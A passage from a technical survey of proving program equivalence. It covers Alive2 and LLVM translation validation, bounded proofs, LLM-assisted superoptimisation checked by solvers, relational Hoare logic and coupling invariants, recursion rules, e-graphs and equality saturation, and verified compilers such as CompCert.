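Poison exists so that a compiler can calculate something before it knows whether the program will need the result. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes another undefined value, undef, which can be different each time the program reads it. Replacing 2x with x + x is wrong when x may be undef, because the two reads of x may differ and give an odd sum. Undef also makes the formula harder to solve, because the solver has to show that each result the new code can produce is allowed by some choice of undefined values in the old code. LLVM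 has since deprecated undef.

### Why solvers often succeed, and where they fail

Deciding whether two Boolean circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. Inequivalence is in NP because an input on which the circuits differ can be checked in polynomial time. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete, reduces to it. Some input makes a Boolean formula true exactly when the formula's circuit is not equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 0. A polynomial-time algorithm that works on every pair of circuits therefore exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

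Circuits from real programs are often much easier to check than the worst case. A modern SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it reaches a contradiction. It then records the combination of values that caused the contradiction, which can rule out billions of other cases at once.

This works especially well if the two programs have related intermediate results, as a program and its optimised version usually do. For the averages, let dᵢ be the carry into column i of the addition in `avg_bits`. Then

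dᵢ = cᵢ AND (aᵢ XOR bᵢ)

in every column. One can prove this for each column from the column before, using only a few variables at a time. The proof therefore grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of input pairs quadruples with each extra bit.

Multiplication has no such simple chain. The number of one-digit products grows with the square of the word width, and two programs that add them in different orders share few intermediate results. Solvers simplify formulas before translating them, for example by putting factors in a fixed order so that x × y and y × x become identical, but the translation into Boolean logic hides most other rules of algebra.

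Division is also hard for solvers. Dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y can never give more than x. Liao and colleagues asked Alive2, the checker used for LLVM, to prove this for 32-bit numbers, and it had not finished after two hours. Their own tool, Trivet, which has a language model write a formal proof, took less than six minutes. On 15 valid rewrites chosen because they are hard for solvers, Alive2 proved five within two hours. On 15 ordinary ones, Alive2 took less than a second each.

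### Alive2 and the LLVM compiler

LLVM is the toolkit behind compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. Proving its roughly 2.6 million lines of code correct is impractical, so Alive2 uses translation validation, which compares a function before and after an optimisation and checks that the new version refines the old one.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and found 121 failures of refinement. The tests had missed these failures because they mostly check whether the optimised code contains some expected text. Fifteen failures came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail, and 43 came from optimisations that are incorrect when a value is undef. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. They also helped rewrite parts of LLVM's language definition, because different parts of the compiler had relied on different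 readings of it.

One bug concerned the sum of four signed bytes, which range from −128 to 127. LLVM replaced ((a + b) + c) + d with (a + c) + (b + d), which needs fewer instructions on a processor that can do two additions at once. For 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original has partial sums of 0, 100 and 0, but the replacement first computes 100 + 100, which overflows. These additions carried a flag that makes signed overflow poison, so a defined result became undefined. The fix removed the flag from the new code.

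*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the machine code that LLVM produces for 64-bit ARM processors. Their tool translates the machine code back into LLVM's language and passes it to Alive2. It found 46 bugs, including one in how LLVM translated code that replaces one byte in a block of 16. If the position was above 15, the original code only produced poison, but the machine code wrote to memory outside the block, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Differential testing could easily miss this, because the damage may not affect the function's output. Berger and colleagues also report that Alive2 has found hundreds of bugs in LLVM, and that more than 1,300 changes to LLVM's code mention it.

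Alive2 reaches a verdict much less often on whole applications. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs of functions that differed before and after optimisation. They limited each solver call to one minute.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| failure of refinement | 84 | 0.3% |
| out of time | 5,472 | 22% |
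| out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Lopes and Regehr name floating-point arithmetic, wide divisions and complicated memory operations as common causes of timeouts. Alive2 also analyses only one function at a time, so it can't check an optimisation that copies one function's code into another.

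### What a bounded proof covers

Alive2 handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times and ignoring every input that needs more rounds. With a limit of ten rounds, it compares `sum_loop` with `sum_formula` for n from 0 to 10. In unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, their results first differ at n = 2³², and finding that difference would take more than four billion copies of the loop body. Alive2 finds the error in `sum_late` at n = 0 even with the lowest limit.

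Checking some optimisations requires a fairly high limit. Lopes and colleagues point out that if a compiler combines 32 rounds of a loop into one, covering two rounds of the new loop takes at least 64 rounds of the original. But higher limits produce larger formulas. In their tests, the number of proofs fell as the limit rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory.

A proof also holds only for the word widths in the formula. For example, replacing x AND 255 with x is correct for bytes but wrong for wider numbers. A bounded proof therefore shows only that, at the chosen widths, the new program refines the old one on every input for which both finish within the limit. It doesn't show that the programs halt.

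If the solver can also prove that no input needs more iterations than the limit, the result covers every run. For example, a loop over the bits of a byte always ends after eight iterations, and much GPU code also has loops of known length. Other loops require a proof by induction that covers any number of iterations.

Even within its bounds, a checker can miss errors if its model of the language or its solver is wrong. Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, and it caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop and another a loop of about 65,000 iterations. It missed the other five because it assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, which is false if the call can reach their addresses. The researchers also found six bugs in the solver, Z3, that could make it give wrong answers.

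### Searching for better code

A superoptimiser searches for the shortest or fastest code that does the same job as the original, whereas an ordinary compiler applies a fixed set of rewrites. It keeps only code that passes the solver's equivalence check. *EPSO* (2025), which optimises small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, uses a common form of this search. It generates a candidate, uses the solver to compare it with the original, and uses any counterexample to narrow the search.

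Suppose the original is `avg_bits`, which has four operations, and the search has so far tested candidates only on the inputs (2, 4) and (10, 20). `avg_sum` has two operations and passes both tests. The solver then returns (200, 100) as a counterexample. Once this pair is added to the tests, the search can reject any other candidate that gets it wrong without calling the solver again.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so superoptimisers mostly work on short pieces of code. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) describes several search methods. One early system for x86 processors tried every short program, while STOKE makes random changes to a program. Souper uses program synthesis to find optimisations for LLVM, and Minotaur builds on Souper.

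Language models can suggest rewrites that these searches miss. In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model short pieces of LLVM code and asked for better versions. Alive2 checked each proposal, and if it was wrong, the model received the counterexample and could try again. In one success, the code limited a signed number x to the range 0 to 255. The original took the smaller of x and 255, treating x as unsigned, then replaced the result with 0 if x was negative. The model's version took the larger of x and 0, then the smaller of that and 255, which saved an instruction. Souper could not find this rewrite because it doesn't support the instruction for taking the smaller of two numbers.

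LPO found 22 of 25 optimisations that people had already reported as missing from LLVM, counting finds across all the models tested, while Souper found 15 and Minotaur found 3. The best model found an average of 15.6 per round with feedback and 10.4 without it. LPO found 62 further candidates, of which LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 and fixed another 13.

A rewrite for particular constants is rarely worth adding to a compiler, so someone has to generalise it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this example:

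((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57  →  (x AND 94) XOR 53

The rule works for any constants p, q and r in place of 173, 94 and 57, if the last constant is (p AND q) XOR r. The LPG system has a language model propose such rules and Alive2 check them. It generalised 90 of 102 rewrites. Of the 81 that use only integers, LPG generalised 74, while Hydra, an earlier tool based on systematic search, generalised 35.

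Alive2 cannot check a rule for all word widths at once, so LPG checks widths up to 64 bits one by one. If a check times out, LPG halves the widths and repeats the check. More rules pass this way, but passing at a smaller width does not prove that a rule is correct at the original width.

*LLM VeriOpt* (2026) uses verification earlier, to guide the reinforcement learning of a model that optimises LLVM code.

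Adding a rule to LLVM means writing C++ code that recognises every piece of code to which the rule applies. Alive2 can check what that C++ code does to particular functions, but not the C++ code itself. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 19 such tasks and tested their work on many variations of the original examples. They counted a rewrite as valid if the resulting code was correct and no slower. No agent matched human developers on both validity and the range of programs improved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the developers on validity but improved far fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash improved about as many programs as the developers did, but its rewrites were valid somewhat less often. Many of the agents' rules were too narrow, and others mishandled undefined behaviour, an error that LLVM's existing tests rarely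 reveal.

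## Proving equivalence of programs with loops and recursion

A proof that covers every number of iterations needs induction. One finds a relation that holds before the loops start and shows that each iteration preserves it. If the two programs are similar, this relation can be very simple, because it only has to describe how the programs differ, not what they compute.

### Why two similar loops can be easier than one

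In a proof about a single loop, this relation is called a loop invariant. The proof that `sum_loop` matches `sum_formula` used the invariant total = i(i+1)/2, which says exactly what the loop has computed after round i. Many loops have no such convenient formula:

```
mix(n):   h = 1
          for i from 1 to n: h = h * h + i
          return h
```

Suppose a programmer changes `h * h + i` to `i + h * h` in a loop that updates h. If we analysed the two versions separately, we would need an exact description of h after every iteration to prove them equivalent. A weaker description, such as "h is positive", would allow the results to differ. If we run the loops side by side, one iteration at a time, we only need to know that the two values of h are equal. They are equal at the start, and each iteration keeps them equal.

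A relation of this kind is called a coupling invariant. It links the states of two programs whenever both reach matched points. Beckert and Ulbrich make the same argument with an arbitrary loop and an exact copy of it. Even these two loops are hard to prove equivalent if the proof treats them one after the other.

### Rules for pairs of programs

Hoare logic is a standard system for proofs about single programs. Its statements have the form {φ} P {ψ}, which means that if P starts in a state satisfying φ and halts, its final state satisfies ψ. Relational Hoare logic, which Nick Benton introduced in 2004, makes statements about two programs with separate variables:

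{φ} P₁ ~ P₂ {ψ}

This means that if φ holds between the starting states and both programs halt, then ψ holds between their final states. For partial equivalence, φ is equality of the inputs and ψ is equality of the outputs.

The rule for sequences lets us cut two long programs into matching pieces:

if {φ} P₁ ~ P₂ {χ} and {χ} Q₁ ~ Q₂ {ψ}, then {φ} P₁; Q₁ ~ P₂; Q₂ {ψ}

A piece that is the same in both programs takes almost no work, because equal starting states lead to equal final states.

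The rule for matched loops needs a coupling invariant I. For the loops `while b₁: B₁` and `while b₂: B₂`, it has two conditions:

1. Whenever I holds, b₁ and b₂ are both true or both false.
2. {I and b₁ and b₂} B₁ ~ B₂ {I}

If both conditions hold, then

{I} while b₁: B₁ ~ while b₂: B₂ {I and not b₁ and not b₂}

Condition 1 ensures that the loops run for the same number of rounds, so if the loop bodies always halt, the loops halt on the same inputs. Condition 2 is the induction step.

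### A product program

Each of these programs adds up the n values f(0), f(4), f(8) and so on. Here f can be any function that always halts and changes no variables.

```
fresh(n):   s = 0                    running(n):   t = 0
            i = 0                                  k = 0
            while i < n:                           while k < 4 * n:
                s = s + f(4 * i)                       t = t + f(k)
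                i = i + 1                              k = k + 4
            return s                               return t
```

`fresh` computes 4·i in every iteration, while `running` adds 4 to the previous value. Compilers often replace multiplication with addition in this way, which is called strength reduction, because addition can be faster.

A product program does the work of both programs, so that a verification tool for single programs can check how they relate. Beckert and Ulbrich trace the general method to a 2011 paper by Gilles Barthe and colleagues. For these two loops, the product program is:

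```
product(n):   s = 0;  i = 0
              t = 0;  k = 0
              assert (i < n) == (k < 4 * n)
              while i < n:
                  s = s + f(4 * i);  i = i + 1
                  t = t + f(k);      k = k + 4
                  assert (i < n) == (k < 4 * n)
              assert s == t
```

The coupling invariant is k = 4·i and s = t. We can verify it as follows.

- **At entry**, all four variables are 0, so both equations hold.
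- **After each iteration**, they still hold. If k = 4·i beforehand, then f(k) = f(4·i), so s and t grow by the same amount. The new value of k is 4·i + 4, which is 4 times the new value of i.
- **At exit**, s = t, so the results are equal. The loops also exit together, because i < n exactly when 4·i < 4·n, which is the same as k < 4·n.

The proof assumes nothing about f except that it returns equal results for equal arguments. Both loops run for n rounds, so the programs are fully equivalent.

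As with `sum_formula`, overflow can break this result. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic with n = 2³⁰, 4·n wraps around to 0, so the loop in `running` never executes and the first assertion fails.

A failed assertion does not always mean that the original programs differ. It may only mean that the product program matched their rounds badly.

### When one loop does two rounds at a time

Compilers also unroll loops, which means copying the body so that one round does the work of several. Here is `running` unrolled by two:

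```
twice(n):   t = 0
            k = 0
            while k + 4 < 4 * n:
                t = t + f(k)
                t = t + f(k + 4)
                k = k + 8
            if k < 4 * n: t = t + f(k)
            return t
```

The final `if` handles the last value when n is odd. Suppose we again match one round of `fresh` with one round of `twice`. After the first round, i is 1 and k is 8, so k = 4·i is false. We could use k = 8·i instead, but the sums no longer match. After r rounds, t − s is the sum of the r values from f(4r) to f(8r − 4), and an invariant would have to describe this growing difference. The loops also finish at different times. For n = 10, `twice` leaves its loop after 5 rounds, when `fresh` still has 5 to go.

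Beckert and Ulbrich describe a looser product program that continues while either loop has rounds left and runs each body only if its own test is true. It allows for different numbers of rounds, but the two sums still drift apart. A better repair is to match two rounds of `fresh` with one round of `twice`:

```
while i + 1 < n:
    s = s + f(4 * i);  i = i + 1
    s = s + f(4 * i);  i = i + 1
    t = t + f(k);      t = t + f(k + 4);  k = k + 8
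if i < n:      s = s + f(4 * i)
if k < 4 * n:  t = t + f(k)
assert s == t
```

The original invariant, k = 4·i and s = t, now holds before and after every combined round. It also implies that both programs have one value left to add or both have none. In *Automated Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, Hamza and Fedyukovich propose automating this kind of repair by rearranging the programs before comparing them step by step.

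Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, met the same problem in a program that counts the decimal digits of a number. The simple version divides by 10 in every round. The optimised version, about seven times faster on large numbers, mostly uses comparisons and divides by 10,000 once for every four digits. Their tool, Rêve, could not match one round with four. After the researchers unrolled the simple loop by hand, Rêve found an invariant in 11.3 seconds. Its main part was

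10·n₁ ≤ n₂ ≤ 10·n₁ + 9

which says that n₁ is n₂ divided by 10 and rounded down.

Some pairs of programs have no useful matching. Beckert and Ulbrich point out that mergesort and bubblesort go through such different intermediate states that it is easier to prove each one sorts correctly than to match their states.

### A rule for recursion

For recursive functions, Godlin and Strichman give a rule that needs no invariant from the user. It replaces the recursive calls in both functions with calls to the same unknown function U. If the two bodies then return equal results for every input and every possible U, the original functions are partially equivalent.

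Here are two ways to add the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
sum_a(n):   if n == 0: return 0         sum_b(n):   if n < 1: return 0
            return n + sum_a(n - 1)                 return sum_b(n - 1) + n
```

After the replacement, the last lines return n + U(n − 1) and U(n − 1) + n. These are equal whatever U is, and both functions return 0 when n is 0. The bodies contain no loops or recursion, so a solver can check this automatically.

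The rule can assume that the recursive calls agree without being circular, because its justification is by induction on the depth of the calls. If neither function makes a recursive call, the solver's check covers the whole run. Otherwise, the inner calls have a smaller depth, so by induction they return equal results for equal arguments. They therefore behave like calls to a single function U, and the check of the bodies applies again.

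This induction covers only runs that halt, so the rule proves only partial equivalence. Suppose the first line of `sum_b` returned `0 * sum_b(n)` instead of 0. With U in place of the call, the result would still be 0, and the rule would still succeed. But `sum_b` would call itself forever on every input.

Godlin and Strichman therefore have a second rule, which covers halting. If two functions are partially equivalent and always make their recursive calls under the same conditions and with the same arguments, they halt on the same inputs. The original `sum_a` and `sum_b` both call themselves on n − 1 exactly when n is positive, so they are fully equivalent, and the proof does not need to show that either function halts.

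The first rule fails on some equivalent pairs. This version adds two numbers per call:

```
sum_c(n):   if n <= 1: return n
            return n + (n - 1) + sum_c(n - 2)
```

After the replacement, `sum_a` returns n + U(n − 1) and `sum_c` returns n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2). If U always returns 0, the results for n = 5 are 5 and 9, so the rule cannot prove that `sum_a` and `sum_c` are equivalent, although they are. As with loops, unrolling makes the proof succeed. If we expand the call in `sum_a` once, both functions return n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2) for every n ≥ 2, and they agree on 0 and 1 without using U.

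The proof can also fail when the two functions stop recursing at different inputs. If one stops at n = 1 and the other at n = 0, then for n = 1 the first returns 1 and the second returns 1 + U(0), which could be any value. Strichman and Veitsman (2016), in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions*, solve this by splitting the proof. They follow the real calls for inputs on which either function stops and use U for the rest.

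Functions with several recursive calls need a more careful choice of which calls to unroll. In *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, one function computes Fibonacci numbers as F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) and another as F(n − 2) + F(n − 2) + F(n − 3). The tool has to unroll only the first function's call on n − 1. To find this out, it gives a solver the claim that no choice of unrollings makes the two sets of arguments equal, and the solver returns the right choice as a counterexample. No unrolling helps if one function adds up a list from the front and the other from the back.

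Unrolling cannot fix every failed proof. Godlin and Strichman give a version of the sum that adds n to the recursive result only if that result is at least 0. The result is never negative, so the test changes nothing. But U, which replaces the recursive call in the proof, may return a negative number, and then the two function bodies return different results. The proof would need the extra fact that these functions never return negative numbers.

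The rule is useful for regression verification because it lets a tool compare two versions of a large program one pair of functions at a time. The tool RVT turns loops into recursive functions and starts with functions that call no others. Once it has proved two functions partially equivalent, it replaces both with the same unknown function wherever other functions call them. Each check is then about as large as the pair of functions being compared, however large the program is.

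### Searching for an invariant

One way to find an invariant is to fix its form and solve for the unknown coefficients. For `fresh` and `running`, we could try the template k = c·i + d. At entry, i and k are both 0, so d = 0. Each iteration adds 1 to i and 4 to k, so c = 4. This method works only if some relation of the chosen form is a suitable invariant. Godlin and Strichman's rule can be seen as a fixed template, "equal arguments give equal results".

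Rêve leaves the form more open. Felsing and colleagues compared the usual recursive sum with a version that carries a running total s. The plain version computes g(n) = g(n − 1) + n, and the other passes s + n to its next call. Let C(n, s, r₁, r₂) be an unknown relation between the arguments and the two results. In slightly simplified form, it must satisfy three conditions for whole numbers n ≥ 0:

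1. C(0, s, 0, s) is true.
2. If n > 0 and C(n − 1, s + n, r₁, r₂) is true, then C(n, s, r₁ + n, r₂) is true.
3. If C(n, 0, r₁, r₂) is true, then r₁ = r₂.

Condition 1 covers the end of the recursion, condition 2 covers one more call, and condition 3 is the desired result. Conditions of this form are called Horn clauses, and several solvers can search for a relation that satisfies them. The solver Eldarica found r₁ + s = r₂ in about three seconds. This relation contains neither products of variables nor the formula n(n + 1)/2, which both programs compute.

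The researchers tested Rêve and RVT on 23 pairs of equivalent programs and 9 pairs of non-equivalent programs. Each pair had 16 to 53 lines of code in total, and each attempt had a ten-minute limit.

| Tool | Equivalent pairs proved | Differing pairs refuted |
|---|---|---|
| RVT | 8 of 23 | 0 of 9 |
| Rêve with Z3 | 4 of 23 | 9 of 9 |
| Rêve with Eldarica | 20 of 23 | 9 of 9 |

RVT did not declare any of the differing pairs equivalent, but it could not prove them different because its counterexamples may depend on an impossible U. Rêve gave both solvers the same kind of conditions, so the gap between 4 and 20 comes from how well they search for invariants.

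Rêve with Eldarica failed on three pairs. In one, two iterations of the first program matched one iteration of the second. Another used remainders to imitate integer overflow. The third was the Ackermann function, in which the result of one recursive call is an argument of another. RVT proved that pair in less than a second. The 20 successes include the digit-counting program that the researchers unrolled by hand.

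Godlin and Strichman, in *Regression verification*, say that their automatic invariant is enough in most practical cases. RVT's score of 8 out of 23 does not settle that claim, because the test pairs were not a sample of ordinary code changes. Three of the pairs were examples that Godlin and Strichman had given of what their method cannot handle. Rêve's results apply to a small language that has integers of any size but no arrays, and Rêve assumes that every program halts.

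### Replacing loops with formulas

Lopes and Monteiro, in *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, remove loops altogether. Their tool, CORK, describes each loop by recurrences, equations that give a variable's value after m rounds in terms of its value one round earlier. In `running`, for example,

k(m) = k(m − 1) + 4,  k(0) = 0

has the solution k(m) = 4m. The loop ends after the first m for which 4m < 4n is false, so m = n. CORK puts such formulas in place of both loops and checks the remaining loop-free programs.

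A recurrence solver cannot handle an unknown function such as f, so CORK replaces it with a polynomial with unknown coefficients. If f(v) becomes a·v + b, both `fresh` and `running` return 2a·n(n − 1) + b·n.

The polynomial must have a high enough degree, or different programs may look equal. Lopes and Monteiro use degree one in a similar example with one call in each loop, but degree one is not always enough. Suppose one program adds up f(0) through f(2m) and another returns (2m + 1)·f(m). If f(v) = a·v + b, the results are always equal, but if f(v) = v² and m = 1, they are 5 and 3.

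Lopes and Monteiro tested CORK on 18 general compiler optimisations. In each, a symbol stands for arbitrary code, so one proof covers every program to which the optimisation applies. CORK proved 17 of them, including unrolling and strength reduction, in at most 30 seconds each. An earlier tool, PEC, proved 15 according to its published results, but five of those required a special method for reordering loops. CORK failed on loop flattening, which merges nested loops into one, because its recurrence solver could not handle integer division. All 18 optimisations were correct, so the experiment did not test whether CORK would accept an incorrect one.

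CORK cannot handle a loop that contains an `if` whose outcome changes between iterations, or an inner loop whose number of iterations depends on the outer loop. These restrictions exclude much ordinary code.

### Learning from test runs

Test runs can suggest how to match two loops. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to compare compiled x86-64 code. Its black box checker needs no information about which compiler produced the code or which optimisations it applied.

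In the main example, both programs flip all the bits of every number in a list. The first program's loop handles one number per iteration and counts them with i. The second program's loop handles two numbers per iteration, after the program handles a single number if the list's length is odd. If the second program's loop runs r times, the first program's loop runs either 2r or 2r + 1 times, so no fixed ratio relates the two iteration counts.

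1. It runs both programs on the same test inputs and records their states.
2. It guesses a relation that identifies matching states. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so a good guess here is start + 4·i = position, where `start` is the address of the list in the first program and `position` is the address that the second program has reached. This means that both are about to process the same number. For a list of five numbers, it matches the states in which 1, 3 and 5 numbers are finished.
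3. It uses the code that ran between matched states to build a combined program.
4. It looks for relations that hold in all the matched states, such as "both programs have the same number of items left".
5. It asks an SMT solver to prove that these relations hold for all inputs and that the combined program covers every possible pair of paths. It also checks that neither program can stand still forever while the other keeps running.

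If the proof fails, the checker tries another guess, and it returns "unknown" when it has no guesses left. Poor tests can therefore prevent a proof but cannot cause a false one. For example, if every test list had an even length, the combined program would lack the path for odd lengths, and step 5 would fail.

Churchill and colleagues verified compiler optimisations in 56 benchmarks derived from a test suite for vectorising compilers, which rewrite loops to process several items at once. They also verified the GNU C Library's hand-optimised version of `strlen`, the C function that finds the length of a string. Such proofs can take a lot of computing power, and the original system spread its solver tasks over many cloud machines. The public version, *pldi19 equivalence checker*, uses a single processor core and can reliably check `strlen` but only some of the vectorisation benchmarks.

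### Checking an invariant and finding one

To check a proposed invariant, a solver only has to decide a few loop-free formulas. The check is the same whether a programmer, a search tool or a language model proposed the invariant. The formulas can always be decided if they use fixed-width numbers, or whole numbers with addition, comparison, multiplication by constants and unknown functions. The invariant for `fresh` and `running` gives formulas of this kind. If whole-number variables can be multiplied together, checking can be undecidable, because the formulas can express any Diophantine equation.

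No method can find a checkable invariant for every equivalent pair of total programs. If one could, trying all invariants in turn would confirm every equivalence, which is impossible, as the example of `alarm` and `zero` showed. An unlimited search therefore never ends for some equivalent pairs. Felsing and colleagues note that Horn solvers usually run forever in such cases.

Solvers limited to addition and multiplication by constants cannot express the invariant needed to prove `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` equivalent. `sum_formula` has no loop to match, so the invariant must imply that total is exactly n(n + 1)/2 when the loop ends. A recurrence solver easily finds this formula, but Lopes and Monteiro point out that solving recurrences is undecidable in general. Full arithmetic, with multiplication and quantifiers, can express a suitable invariant for every partially equivalent pair of programs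 on whole numbers, but no algorithm can check every proposed invariant.

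## Deriving the optimised program by proven rewriting steps

Testing, solvers and coupling invariants all compare two finished programs, and the hard part is finding out why the programs agree. Deriving the second program from the first in small steps avoids that search. If every step uses a rule already proved to preserve the function, the result is equivalent to the original by construction. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, calls this an important alternative to how people now use AI coding agents.

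### A derivation, and a false rule

In this derivation a is an unsigned byte, so arithmetic wraps around at 256. The rule behind each step is on the right.

```
a * 6 + a * 10
a * (6 + 10)       x * y + x * z  →  x * (y + z)
a * 16             6 + 10         →  16
a << 4             x * 16         →  x << 4
```

Here `<< 4` moves the binary digits four places to the left. This one shift replaces two multiplications and an addition. The last line doesn't need to be checked against the first, because replacing part of an expression with an equal part never changes the value of the whole, and equality is transitive. If each step agreed only within a tolerance, the last line could differ from the first by more than that tolerance.

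A rule must hold for everything its variables can stand for. The rule x × 0 → 0 holds for bytes, but if x can be a call that runs forever, the rule turns a program that never halts into one that returns 0. A solver can often prove rules about fixed-width integers. Bolz-Tereick (2024), in *Finding Simple Rewrite Rules for the JIT with Z3*, checks rules such as x + 0 → x this way for PyPy, a fast implementation of Python. Each rule needs only one proof, however often the compiler applies it.

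A single false rule can ruin a derivation:

```
(a * 2) / 2
a * (2 / 2)        (x * y) / z  →  x * (y / z)
a * 1              x / x        →  1, if x is not 0
a                  x * 1        →  x
```

The first rule, which Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020) use in the introductory example of *egg*, holds for fractions but not for bytes. If a is 200, doubling it gives 400, which wraps around to 144, and the original program halves that and returns 72. The derived program returns 200, even though the other two steps are correct.

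One false equation can lead a system to accept any two expressions as equal. If it accepts 72 = 200, it can subtract 72 from both sides to get 0 = 128, divide by 128 to get 0 = 1, and multiply by x to get 0 = x for every x.

### E-graphs and equality saturation

Even with true rules, the order of the steps matters. Suppose an optimiser starts from (a × 2) − a and has three rules, all true of bytes:

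1. x × 2 → x << 1
2. x × 2 → x + x
3. (x + y) − y → x

If the optimiser applies rule 1 first, it gets (a << 1) − a, and no other rule fits. If it applies rule 2 first, it gets (a + a) − a, which rule 3 reduces to a. Compiler writers call this dependence on rule order the phase-ordering problem.

An e-graph avoids the problem by keeping the old expression whenever a rule adds a new one. It sorts expressions into classes whose members are all equal. Larger expressions refer to classes rather than particular members, so D in the table stands for any member of the class containing a × 2. The constants also have classes, which the table omits.

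| Step | Class of a | Class D | Class of the whole expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | a × 2 | D − a |
| rule 1 | a | a × 2, a << 1 | D − a |
| rule 2 | a | a × 2, a << 1, a + a | D − a |
| rule 3 | a, D − a | a × 2, a << 1, a + a | now the same as the class of a |

Because D contains a + a, rule 3 applies and merges two classes. Another round of the rules adds nothing, so the e-graph is saturated. Equality saturation means applying all the rules repeatedly until this happens or the process reaches a limit on time or size. The last step, extraction, picks the member of the original expression's class that needs the least computation. Here that is a, which needs no operations.

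An e-graph merges classes using union-find, the data structure that also keeps track of merged states when comparing finite automata. One merge can force others. If a and b turn out to be equal, the e-graph must also merge a + 1 with b + 1. Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* that an e-graph is a deterministic automaton that reads expressions instead of strings, with the classes as its states.

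Sharing saves a lot of space. In one of their examples, an expression uses an operation f seven times, and a rule allows g to replace f whenever its two arguments are equal. The expression therefore has 2⁷ = 128 versions, which fit into 4 classes with 7 entries in total.

But e-graphs can still grow very quickly. Zucker (2026), in *Lambda MicroEgg*, started with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 and two rules, one for swapping the terms of a sum and one for moving its brackets. The e-graph saturated after about 1.5 seconds with 57,012 entries in 1,023 classes. It has one class for each non-empty selection of the ten numbers. It has one entry for each number and one for each way to split a selection into a left and a right part. By the same count, a sum of twenty numbers needs about 3.5 billion entries.

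Production compilers therefore use restricted e-graphs. Cranelift, an open-source compiler backend for four processor families, uses a form without cycles, which *ægraphs* (Fallin, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### What saturation decides

An e-graph can also compare two given programs. *HEC* (2025) puts both into one e-graph and reports them as equivalent if they end up in the same class. This can be faster than using a general solver such as Z3. Willsey and colleagues used their e-graph library, egg, to repeat part of an earlier project that had used Z3 to check equations for optimising neural networks. Z3 took 24.65 seconds and egg took 1.56.

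Suciu and colleagues prove a result for rules that also run in reverse and have the same variables on both sides. If saturation finishes with only such rules, two expressions in the e-graph are in the same class exactly when the rules imply that they are equal. Programs in different classes may still compute the same function, because the rules may not imply every true equality.

Saturation may never finish. For example, the rule even(x) → even(x + 2) is true, but applying it repeatedly from even(a) adds a + 2, then (a + 2) + 2, and so on, each in a new class. Suciu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether saturation finishes for given rules and a given expression. Deciding whether it finishes for every starting expression is Π⁰₂-complete, the same level as program equivalence.

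When saturation stops at a limit, the merges made so far are still correct if the rules are, but two expressions in different classes may still be equal, because the next round might have merged them. One-way rules can miss an equality even after saturation. Rules 1 and 2 above imply that a << 1 equals a + a, because both equal a × 2, but an e-graph that starts with only a << 1 and a + a never creates a × 2, so it never merges them. The rules may also be too weak to prove an equality, such as that between a × b and b × a when no rule swaps factors. An e-graph can therefore prove two expressions equivalent, but if it doesn't merge them, the result is "unknown", and any counterexample has to come from another method.

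*Checking Equality-Saturation Merge and Extraction Certificates* provides a formally proved checker for the record of merges, so the user does not have to trust the search. It also includes a proof that, for e-graphs without cycles, extraction finds the lowest-cost expression when an expression's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts.

### Proving a compiler once or checking every run

A verified compiler comes with a proof that its output is correct for every program it accepts. The best-known example is CompCert, which translates most of C into machine code for several kinds of processor. Its theorem is that the machine code refines the source program. For most passes, the proof relates the states of the program before the pass to those of the program after it, much as a coupling invariant does, but the relation has to work for every source program rather than for one pair of programs.

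According to Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024), CompCert had taken six person-years by 2018 and contained about 100,000 lines of program and proof. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random C programs reported that CompCert's development version was the only one they had not found generating wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent testing it. However, CompCert does little optimisation.

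Translation validation instead checks the output of each run, so it also works with a compiler that nobody has proved correct. Alive2 does this for LLVM. Another project validated the machine code that GCC produced for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,500 lines of C. The checker confirmed almost all of the code in an hour at a low level of optimisation, and about 55% in 4.5 hours at the next level.

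The table extends a comparison from a University of Washington course.

| | Verified compiler | Translation validation |
|---|---|---|
| When the proof happens | once, before release | at every compilation |
| Main cost | years of expert work on the proof | building the checker, then computing time on each run |
| Coverage | every program the compiler accepts | the pairs that the checker can confirm |
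| After a change to the compiler | someone must repair the proof | the checker often still works |
| What the user must trust | the proof checker and the definitions of both languages | the validator, its solver and the definitions of both languages |

The two approaches work well together. CompCert uses validation for register allocation, the step that chooses which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory. Checking an allocation is much easier than proving the code that finds it correct, so CompCert's developers proved the checker correct instead. Users therefore don't have to trust either the allocator or the checker.

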